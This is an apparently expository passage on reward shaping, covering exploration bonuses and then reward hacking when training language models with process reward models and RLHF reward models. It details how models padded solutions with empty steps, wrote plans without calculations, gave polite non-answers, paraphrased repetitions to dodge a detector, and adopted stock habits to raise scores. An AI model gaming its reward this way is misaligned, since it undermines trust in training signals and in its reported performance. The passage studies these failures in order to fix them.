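These were small worlds with short episodes. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents typically need a novelty bonus to find any. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the earlier methods on this game and found that none did better than the plain RND bonus.

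PBIM never scored a point, with or without normalisation, because the penalty that cancels each bonus must grow to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 640-step episode requires a penalty of about 620 at the end. In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can last 4,500 steps, the penalty can reach around 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues observed penalties of this size, after which the agent chose to stand still at every step. The discounted bonuses and penalties summed to zero, as the proof requires, but the penalties were too large for any learning algorithm to use.

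Taking bonuses back sooner avoids the explosion. With GRM, a delay of one step worked best, but agents still scored significantly lower than with plain RND (p = 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without). A deduction so soon after the bonus also cancels much of the incentive to explore. PIES did well at first, then declined as its weight approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues attribute its early success to the default RND bonus being too large.

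Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), leaves a bonus alone unless it would change which actions look better than average. The agent needs two critics, one that estimates future task rewards and one that estimates future bonuses. For a given state, let V_E and V_I be the task return and the bonus return that the agent can expect under its current policy. Let Q_E be the task return after a particular action, F the bonus for that action and V_I(s′) the bonus return from the next state. The program calculates

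Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

and adds a correction to the bonus:

- If Q_E is below V_E, the action is worse than average for the task. The correction is Ω − ε when that is negative and 0 otherwise, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- If Q_E is at least V_E, the correction is Ω when that is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent expects 10 from the task and 2 from bonuses. Watching a television would lower its task return to 9.8 but earn a bonus of 1 now, and the expected bonus return from the next state would be 2. With γ at 0.99, watching is worth 9.8 + 1 + 1.98 = 12.78, compared with an average of 12. Ω is therefore −0.78, so the program cuts the bonus to just under 0.22 and the total to just under 12. If the bonus were only 0.1, watching would be worth 11.88 and the program would leave the bonus unchanged.

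Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policies without requiring episodes or restricting how the bonus depends on later actions. It also allows bonuses that cannot be expressed with a potential. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every return without changing how policies rank, but GRM would cancel it completely.

The proof assumes that the critics are accurate and that training settles only on "stable" policies, where no policy that differs by one action in one state is strictly preferable. Critics are unlikely to be accurate when rewards are rare. If the critic expects no task reward from any action, Q_E and V_E are both zero everywhere, and the correction can raise bonuses but never lower them. The correction therefore doesn't stop the television from distracting an agent that has not yet found any reward.

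Because the critics are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, which phases the correction in gradually. They ran each version 20 times. All three versions scored higher on average than plain RND and significantly higher than PIES and GRM, but only ADOPES beat RND significantly (p = 0.038). Since they compared three versions with the same baseline, this is weak evidence that the correction improves on the plain bonus, but stronger evidence that the bonus stays useful under it, which it did not under the earlier methods. RND agents in this game are also known to seek out danger for its novelty ("dancing with skulls"), but the experiment measured scores and did not show whether the correction reduced this behaviour.

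### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Taking every bonus back at the end of an episode treats whatever the agent has learned as worthless from then on. Lidayan and colleagues object that observations keep their value after an episode ends. They instead define the agent's state as its physical situation together with its history h, everything it has observed since training began. This is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. A potential φ can then measure what the agent knows, and the shaping reward is

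F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

In this framework, information is valuable to the extent that it raises the return an ideal learner could expect from the same physical state. Exploring an empty part of a maze has some value because the learner then has less left to search, but watching random images has none, however unpredictable they are.

Lidayan and colleagues prove two results. The first concerns meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for an agent that learns well across a family of tasks. Only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best learning strategy. They tested this with pairs of levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and gave agents ten pulls to find out which was which. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled the first lever to pay out. Training with this potential found the best strategy faster than training without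 a bonus. When the same number was used as a plain bonus, training produced agents that stuck with the first lever to pay out, even when it was the 10% lever.

The second result covers an ordinary agent learning one task. If φ never decreases during training and has an upper limit, the best policy with the bonus eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy without it. Within any episode, the potentials cancel except for the one at the end, so the agent can gain only by raising φ. Because φ has an upper limit, eventually it can rise only by a negligible amount.

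In an experiment with 100 levers, one lever gives a reward of 10 and the others give nothing. γ is 0.9, and φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried. After the agent has tried k levers, the bonus for pulling an old one is 0.9k − k = −0.1k, and the bonus for pulling a new one is 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every pull, so it no longer favours any lever. In 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the rewarding lever. Agents rewarded for varying their last ten pulls kept switching away from that lever.

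In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock out of a valley, whether shaping helped depended on the choice of potential. A plain bonus for distance from the bottom taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back to gain momentum. When Lidayan and colleagues instead used the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the car lost no reward by rolling back, and over ten runs it learned to reach the goal sooner.

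A prediction-error bonus does not fit this pattern, because the error can rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. The first is an ordinary potential equal to a fixed model's prediction error in each state, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has achieved so far on a fixed set of test transitions. The designer may replace the fixed model and the test set occasionally, but only between episodes. The state in front of a television showing random images may still have a high potential under the fixed model, but the agent gains nothing by staying there, and the images cannot keep raising the accuracy score.

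The designer has to make this conversion by hand, whereas PBIM and ADOPS accept a bonus as it is. The guarantee also holds only once φ has almost stopped rising, which took 100 different pulls in the lever experiment. In a world too large to explore during training, φ may still be rising when training ends, and the agent may still gain by neglecting the task to look for novelty. A related question, which Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved, is how quickly bonuses in general can change without making the learner unstable.

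## Language models that padded their reasoning with empty steps

A weak language model may solve too few maths problems to learn much from rewards for right answers, just as an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge may score too rarely to learn much from points. A process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution, can provide more frequent rewards. Developers had successfully used such scores to pick the best of several finished solutions. When researchers used them as training rewards, a small language model learned to write more and more steps that did nothing.

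### A solution that earned 146

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave the first detailed account of this failure. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model earned a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus a score of at most 1 at the end of each reasoning step.

During training, the solutions grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. One question asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The first five steps of the sampled solution had titles such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Steps much later in the solution consisted of a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji, and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution had a return of 146.42, so it must have contained at least 142 steps.

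At 0.13 each, 39 empty steps earn more reward than a right answer. Like the soccer robot that kept touching the ball, the model could collect a small reward any number of times. Before training, it solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. After one pass through the training questions, it solved 11.16%. The same model trained only on the success reward solved 30.58%.

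The way Gao and colleagues labelled steps may explain why empty ones scored above zero. They had a larger language model finish each partial solution eight times, and they counted the latest step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. This tests whether the solution can still succeed, and adding the word "ready" doesn't prevent that. The scoring model had probably also seen few such steps in training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that training moves a language model towards text increasingly unlike the examples its reward model learned from.

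### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step scores. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r = min(score − η, 0).

If η is 0.5, a good step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and an empty step that scores 0.13 gets −0.37. A hundred empty steps then total −37, whereas under the original reward they totalled 13.

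The second change, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the process reward model because the success reward already covers it. In a three-step solution whose first two steps score 0.9 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, then 0.6, then 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and this total stays the same however many steps the model adds after the first.

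The table shows the percentage of MATH problems that the model solved after training with each reward. In the first column of results, the model always chose the most likely next token, and in the second it sampled at random. The normalised scores are step scores rescaled to a standard range. Accuracy fell during training with the raw and normalised scores, so Gao and colleagues report results from early epochs for those. The other trained models had five epochs of training.

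| Reward | Likeliest token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward and a score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success reward and step scores, 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success reward and normalised step scores, 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success reward and normalised step scores, 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
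| Success reward and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success reward and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success reward, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but there is much weaker evidence that the model learned anything from the repaired step scores. The best version beat the success reward by 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, and Gao and colleagues report a single figure for each reward, with no estimate of variation between runs. When they repeated the comparison on five other models with up to 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired scores changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.68 points.

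### Why penalising length was not enough

In other settings, designers had already tried two simpler remedies for padding: dividing the rewards by the number of steps, and penalising each step. Gao and colleagues tested both on a correct solution to a problem about sharing out 220 baseball cards. They compared the solution's return with the returns of padded copies, which added steps such as "Step done", repeated a middle step, or repeated the sentence that gave the answer.

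Dividing by the number of steps makes the return equal to the average score, which rises whenever the model adds a step that scores above the average. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, for an average of 0.7. If the model repeats its last sentence ten times and each copy scores 0.95, the average rises to 0.89. In the test, copying the answer often enough produced a higher return than the original solution.

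A fixed penalty per step has a similar weakness, because any step that scores more than the penalty still adds reward. An empty step that scores 0.13 gains 0.03 after a penalty of 0.1. A penalty high enough to stop the copies that score 0.95 would make nearly every honest step lose reward too. Gao and colleagues describe their penalty as constant, although their formula makes it grow with the step number. If the penalty were 0.01 for the first step, 0.02 for the second and so on, those copies would still add reward up to the 94th step. All three kinds of padding beat the original solution under the length penalty.

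### Whether it still pays to postpone the answer

Delta fixes the total reward, but PPO evaluates each step by adding up the rewards from that step onwards. This method assumes that a choice cannot affect rewards the model has already received. Delta breaks that assumption because it subtracts the second step's score from the first step's reward, so PPO leaves out the deduction when it evaluates the second step.

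Suppose the model has written one step, which scores 0.9, and can already answer correctly. It can answer in step 2, or write another step that scores 0.6 and answer in step 3. The final step scores 0.8 in both cases, and the Clip threshold is 0.7. The table leaves out the success reward, which is 5 either way.

| Reward | Total, answer in step 2 | Total, answer in step 3 | From step 2 on, answer in step 2 | From step 2 on, answer in step 3 |
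|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores added up | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Clip | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Under Delta, postponing the answer leaves the total at 0.9 but adds 0.6 to the return from step 2 onwards, which is the figure that drives the update. A theorem in the appendix by Gao and colleagues agrees. It puts the return from any step before the last at that step's own score plus the success reward, and the return from the last step at the success reward alone. (The update formula printed after the theorem credits the last step with its score as well, but this contradicts both the theorem and the definition of Delta.)

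The advantage does not grow with the amount of padding, because the return from step 2 onwards is the same whether the model writes one more step or a hundred. But the model faces the same choice again at step 3 and at every later step. The success reward limits the padding. If a right answer is worth 5, training favours an extra step that scores 0.6 as long as it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 12 percentage points. For an empty step that scores 0.13, the limit is 2.6 points. Delta therefore leaves a weak incentive to pad, which the tests on padded solutions could not have revealed because they compared totals.

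Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because every score is then zero or negative and an extra step never earns more than answering. This may be why the combination did best, although the differences in accuracy are small. The combination also creates a slight incentive to stop early, since the model can avoid a penalty by answering before a step that is likely to score badly.

Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive to postpone. In the last row of the table, the potential is the step score, set to zero for the question and the finished solution, and there is no discounting. Shaping subtracts the previous step's score from the current one, whereas Delta subtracts the next step's score. From step 2 onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −0.9 whatever the model writes, because the sum depends only on step 1's score.

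Delta gives no such guarantee. Its total reward depends on the first step, so it can favour an opening that scores well over one that leads to more right answers. But it does reinforce each step according to that step's own score. Shaping does not do this for an algorithm that learns from full returns. It only subtracts an estimate of how well the solution was going before each step, which can make the updates less noisy.

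*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes using the fraction of valid reasoning steps as a potential, and concludes that the shaping theorem makes process reward models a principled source of rewards. That holds only if the program rewards differences between potentials and sets the potential to zero at the end. In their first experiment, Gao and colleagues used the scores themselves as rewards, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

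### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Adding up step scores is a practice from games and robotics. Developers who use process reward models to choose between finished solutions usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to training in a method called PURE.

PURE gives the worst step and every step before it a return equal to the lowest score, because the earlier steps led the model there. Later steps get zero. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, where a negative score marks a likely mistake. Adding up the scores from each step onward gives returns of 1.5, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, so training would tend to reinforce the opening of a wrong solution. PURE instead gives returns of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.

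An extra step cannot raise the minimum score, so padding earns nothing. Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum so that the rest of the training code can stay the same. They multiply each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where the weights add up to 1 and T is a small number called the temperature, and then sum the results as usual. As T approaches zero, the sum approaches the lowest score.

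Padding can still raise the total under this approximation. If one step scores 0.5 and the others score 0.9, adding a hundred more steps that score 0.9 raises the total from about 0.5 to about 0.76 when T is 0.1, the value that Cheng and colleagues chose. Setting T to 0.01 would prevent this, but in their tests the model then averaged 42.8% across five maths benchmarks, compared with 45.6% when T was 0.1.

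They trained a process reward model on hand-labelled steps, then trained three language models on about 8,000 problems. One version used only step scores, another used only a reward for right answers, and the third used step scores throughout, plus the right answers to about 800 of the problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across the five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

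| Model | Before training | Answers only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with scores for each reasoning step took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as training with scores for answers only. When Cheng and colleagues added up the reasoning-step scores instead, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below where the model had started.

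The best result, 53.3%, is five points higher than training with answers, but nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, on which the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average lead across the other four benchmarks is about 0.6 points. The other two models also did best with the combination, though, and no single benchmark dominated their results.

### Plans without solutions, and no solution at all

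In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues call adding up step scores the main cause of reward hacking with those scores, and Yang and colleagues repeat this in their survey. But only one of the three kinds of gaming that *Stop Summation* records comes from adding up the scores.

A model can also plan a solution without carrying it out. Steps that analyse a problem tend to score higher than steps that calculate, because they contain fewer mistakes. In one example, a model asked for the value of a trigonometric expression wrote seven steps on which identities to use and how to combine them, but never put in the numbers. Adding up the step scores made this worse by raising the probability of the planning steps and lowering that of the flawed calculations.

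In the second kind, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step. The program started a new step at every blank line, so the model stopped using blank lines. It did this because of the baseline, the average performance that training subtracts from each response's reward. An early version subtracted an average for every step. If the baseline is 0.1 per step and three solutions each earn 0.5, the one with a single step ends up at 0.4, the one with three steps at 0.2, and the one with ten steps at −0.5. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum response length, which is the same for every solution.

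The third kind was the most common when training used step scores alone. The model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. A process reward model of this type scores steps from left to right without access to later steps, so its scores cannot account for the missing solution. PURE also favours short answers, because a response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its value.

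This happened in every run that used only step scores. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the step reward kept rising after training step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The figures in the table come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. Including right answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse in the main experiment, because a polite reply to a maths problem earns no success reward.

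Rewarding right answers did not always prevent repetition. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. Training was stable until training step 361, when the model produced some very long, repetitive responses that still reached the right answer. These earned full marks because the checker looked only at the answer. Within five updates, accuracy collapsed and the model was repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

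They then tried marking such responses as wrong, detecting them by how much text recurred word for word within a response. The model switched to repeating content in near-synonyms, which the measure missed, and training collapsed again.

### A bonus for variety in right answers

Language models can also receive novelty bonuses. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, a method that rewards a model for solving the same problem in different ways. The model writes eight responses to each question, and DIVER measures how much each one differs from the other seven, either by its wording or by the share of its formulas that appear in none of the others.

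Hu and colleagues claim that this bonus cannot change the optimal policy because it is potential-based shaping, with the diversity of the response so far as the potential. But the potential isn't zero when the response ends, so the shaping rewards add up to the diversity of the finished response, discounted for its length. This is the plain bonus they set out to avoid. Grześ identified the same problem in his example with two endings. Their proof shifts the value of a finished response by its diversity, although a finished response has no further return to shift.

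They also suspected that the model might exploit the bonus, because variety is much easier to produce than a right answer. They therefore added direct limits:

- Only right answers can earn the bonus.
- The diversity score cannot exceed 0.65. After multiplication by a weight of 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.065, compared with 1 for a right answer.
- The weight falls during training.

The first limit, which gave the bonus only to right answers, mattered most in the tests. When every response could earn the bonus, or only wrong ones could, accuracy dropped and responses became extremely long, since longer text has more room for differences. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Limiting the bonus to right answers avoided both problems.

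The cap on the bonus limits how much accuracy the model can give up and still increase its reward. Writing that is right 94% of the time and always gets the full bonus earns an average reward of 0.94 × 1.065, or about 1.001, barely more than the 1 earned by writing that is always right and gets no bonus.

The cap is less effective in individual updates. DIVER uses GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, and four earn a bonus of 0.04 and four a bonus of 0.06. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the scaled rewards are −1 and +1. A group with four right answers, four wrong answers and no bonus produces the same values. Once the model can solve a problem reliably, training pushes it towards variety as hard as it earlier pushed it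 towards the right answer, unless all eight responses reach the cap.

In the main experiment, DIVER raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks to 43.1%, compared with 40.7% for GRPO without the bonus. On three benchmarks outside maths, the average was 58.8% with the bonus and 55.2% without it. It isn't clear that greater variety explains these gains, because after training the model without the bonus wrote more varied responses by the first of the two measures, scoring 0.805 against 0.702 for DIVER. Perhaps the bonus favours variety among right answers, while the other model's variety included more wrong ones.

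### Step rewards in 2026

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) still found the same failure when it trained language models using only scores from process reward models. The scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stagnated, and the paper attributes 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style. If a reward model scores fluent writing as though it were sound reasoning, a language model can exploit it without collecting reward repeatedly, so neither Delta nor PURE would solve this problem.

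Newer reward formulas still involve a choice between encouraging too many steps and too few. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. A step with a probability of 0.9 earns −0.11 and one with a probability of 0.12 earns −2.12. No step can earn more than zero, so padding never increases the total reward. But if these are the only rewards, the best response is an empty one, which earns zero. The book also warns that step rewards may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

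*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) combines partial credit with explicit penalties. It notes that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps that earn it. In its example, the answer to a calculus problem is 117. A response with that answer gets a base reward of 1, however its steps score. The answer 118, a known near miss, gets a base reward of 0.6, and any other response gets partial credit for its reasoning. The reward program subtracts 0.3 if the scoring model flags the reasoning as going in circles without reaching 117, and 0.5 if the response doesn't end in the required format. The reward can't fall below zero.

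This design stops step scores from competing with a right answer, but its penalty doesn't always discourage repetition. The scoring model detects only whether a response loops, so the penalty is the same for ten loops as for one. Looping also has no effect on the reward of a response that already gets none. Most importantly, the penalty works only if the scoring model detects the repetition, and the word-matching measure used with PURE failed to do so once the model being trained began to paraphrase.

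Process reward models remain more useful for choosing between solutions than for training. Cheng and colleagues used theirs to choose among 1,024 attempts by another model, which raised that model's accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6%. The other model had not trained on the scores, so it had not learned to exploit them. In their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly find that step scores often beat whole-solution scores for selection and search, but that their advantage in training is less clear and that severe reward hacking can occur.

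Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. The results so far favour training mainly on the final answer when a program can check it, with step scores as a bounded supplement. Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers have to rely on a learned score for the whole response in those cases.

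## Learned preference scores that stop paying for more

No program can check whether a story is good or whether advice is kind. Instead, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human comparisons of answers, train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. The reward model gives one score to the whole answer, so the policy cannot collect a separate reward for each extra step, as it did with the padded maths solutions. But the score has no upper limit, and a policy that keeps raising it will eventually write worse answers.

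### From comparisons to a score

People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88%. With a 4-point lead, it is 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. As Liu and colleagues note, this constrains only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a request would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 6 means little without the score of another answer to the same request.

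The reward model may learn to give higher scores for features that merely accompany good answers. If people often chose the longer answer because it was more thorough, the score may rise with length alone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes this to the dense internal features behind the score, which are opaque and so make such accidental correlations easy to exploit.

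Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe how, as training continues, the policy learns to exploit weaknesses in the reward model and its answers become repetitive or too cautious. In one case from the experiments below, a user asked a model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The model wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling but gave no prices.

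### An S-shaped reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, left the reward model alone and changed how its score becomes a reward. They propose two principles. The reward should have a limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the answer's score r with the score r_ref of an answer that the starting model wrote to the same request:

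reward = σ(r − r_ref).

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. By default, Fu and colleagues average it over ten reference answers, but using only one worked about as well.

The table shows the reward for an answer when the reference answer scores 0.

| Raw score | Reward | Gain from the last 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
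| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.002 |

Raising the raw score from 0 to 2 adds about 178 times as much reward as raising it from 6 to 8. Without the transformation, each increase would add 2.

Fu and colleagues also compared these probabilities with the judgements of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points over the reference, and then diverged. The curve flattens in this unreliable region, but moving from 0.8 to 1 still adds 0.2 to the reward, two-fifths of everything a policy can gain by improving on the reference.

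### What happened in training

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. It also scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10 on a second benchmark, MT-Bench.

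| Reward | Win rate against the starting model (%) | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of an S-shaped reward | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Reward model averaged from five others | 60.7 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
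| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Clipping seems to satisfy the first principle, but its limits were one standard deviation above and below the running average, so they could rise with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce the decline.

The position of the limit also matters. Fu and colleagues tried an S-shaped curve that stays almost flat near the reference score and climbs steeply around 3 points above it. The policy learned slowly at first and exploited the reward model later. PAR is steepest at the reference score, where training begins.

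The win rate of 0.1% makes the raw score look worse than it would in careful use, because a developer could have stopped training before the collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that it leaves more time to stop training. When they doubled the training time, the win rates of the two closest competitors fell while PAR's stayed high.

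They also gave the standard safeguard, the KL penalty, an unusually low weight of 0.005. This penalty reduces the reward as the policy makes its answers more probable than they were under the starting model. In the test of fixed ceilings, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 was enough to improve the win rate.

A second set of experiments covered four models and several algorithms. With PPO and the raw score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero, while PAR kept training stable. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and to about 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B's final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with PAR (81%).

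Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works mainly by helping the critic, which has trouble learning to predict very large rewards. They support this with a proof that the variance of the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)², but with their γ of 0.999 that limit is a million, which is too high to give the claim much support. A simpler and stronger argument is that a single reward between 0 and 1, leaving aside the KL penalty, cannot have a variance above 0.25.

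GRPO can also undo the flattening. If half the answers in a group score 6 and half score 8, GRPO's rescaling within the group turns the raw scores into −1 and +1. It does the same to the corresponding shaped rewards, 0.9975 and 0.9997. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the PPO code also rescaled its updates within each batch.

### The same answer still comes first

The S-shaped curve always rises, so it never changes which of two answers to the same request has the higher reward. If a direct answer scores 2 and a padded one scores 8, their rewards are 0.881 and 0.9997, and a policy that could choose freely would still write the padded answer. The same is true of any other bounded transformation that always rises. A hard ceiling would give the two answers equal rewards if both reached it, much as a cap on points left the racing boat with no reason to do more, but it would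 not rank the direct answer higher.

The transformation does reduce the flaw's weight relative to other considerations. With a KL weight of 0.005, the 6 extra raw points would justify making each token of a 500-token answer about 11 times as probable as before, on average. The extra 0.119 under PAR would justify an average increase of only about 5% per token.

PAR can also change how risky policies rank against steady ones. Suppose one policy always scores 2, while another scores 8 half the time and −2 the other half. The risky policy has the higher average raw score, 3 against 2, but its average reward under PAR is only 0.56, against 0.88 for the steady one. PAR can therefore remove the advantage of a trick that often fails, but a trick that works every time still earns the highest reward.

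The drawback is that PAR treats deserved and undeserved high scores alike. An excellent answer that merits 8 receives almost no more reward than one that merits 6. To rank the direct answer above the padded one, the designer has to identify what is wrong with the padding.

### Dynalize: writing penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method called Dynalize, in which a second language model looks for bad habits while training is under way. It repeats this loop:

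1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores. Labels show which answers scored above the average for their request, because those are the ones that training will reinforce.
2. It describes any flaw that the high-scoring answers share, in a form that a judge can check on a single answer. The flaw must appear in answers to at least two requests.
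3. Another pass removes proposals that duplicate an existing penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller model checks every new answer against the whole list. The reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
5. If none of the sampled answers triggers a penalty, the program drops it from the list.

The search for new penalties runs in the background, so training does not have to wait for it.

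Baldo and colleagues tested this on two tasks, each with its own reward model. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories. They trained the same 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each task and measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (scored from 0 to 100).

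| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Average reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize did better on both benchmarks with a lower score from the reward model. Its results also fell after their peak, though by less. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges found a similar lead in counselling. Baldo and colleagues do not report results from other judges for the stories.

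About half of the gain in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which lowers the score for repeated phrases and formulaic structure, close to what the penalties target. The instructions to GLM 5.2 named several typical habits, including excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings, so it did not identify all of the habits on its own.

### Habits that are harmless once

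Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless, but with the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that did so grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew similarly until a penalty covered this opening. In the story-writing task, almost every story written without penalties eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the request. A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect this repetition, but Dynalize can because GLM 5.2 reads answers to many requests together.

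Some habits also spread to the reasoning the policy writes before its answer, even though the reward model never scores that reasoning. In creative writing without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

The penalties did not remove every habit. Common ones persisted at low rates, while some rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. As with the fixed penalty per reasoning step, a habit still raises the total score if it adds more than the penalty deducts. Repeating the habit within an answer also brings no further deduction. Overlapping penalties can add up, though. Despite the check for duplicates, five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques, so one short lecture could lose as much as 2.5 points. Dropped penalties sometimes had to return. In creative writing, the penalty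 for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45.

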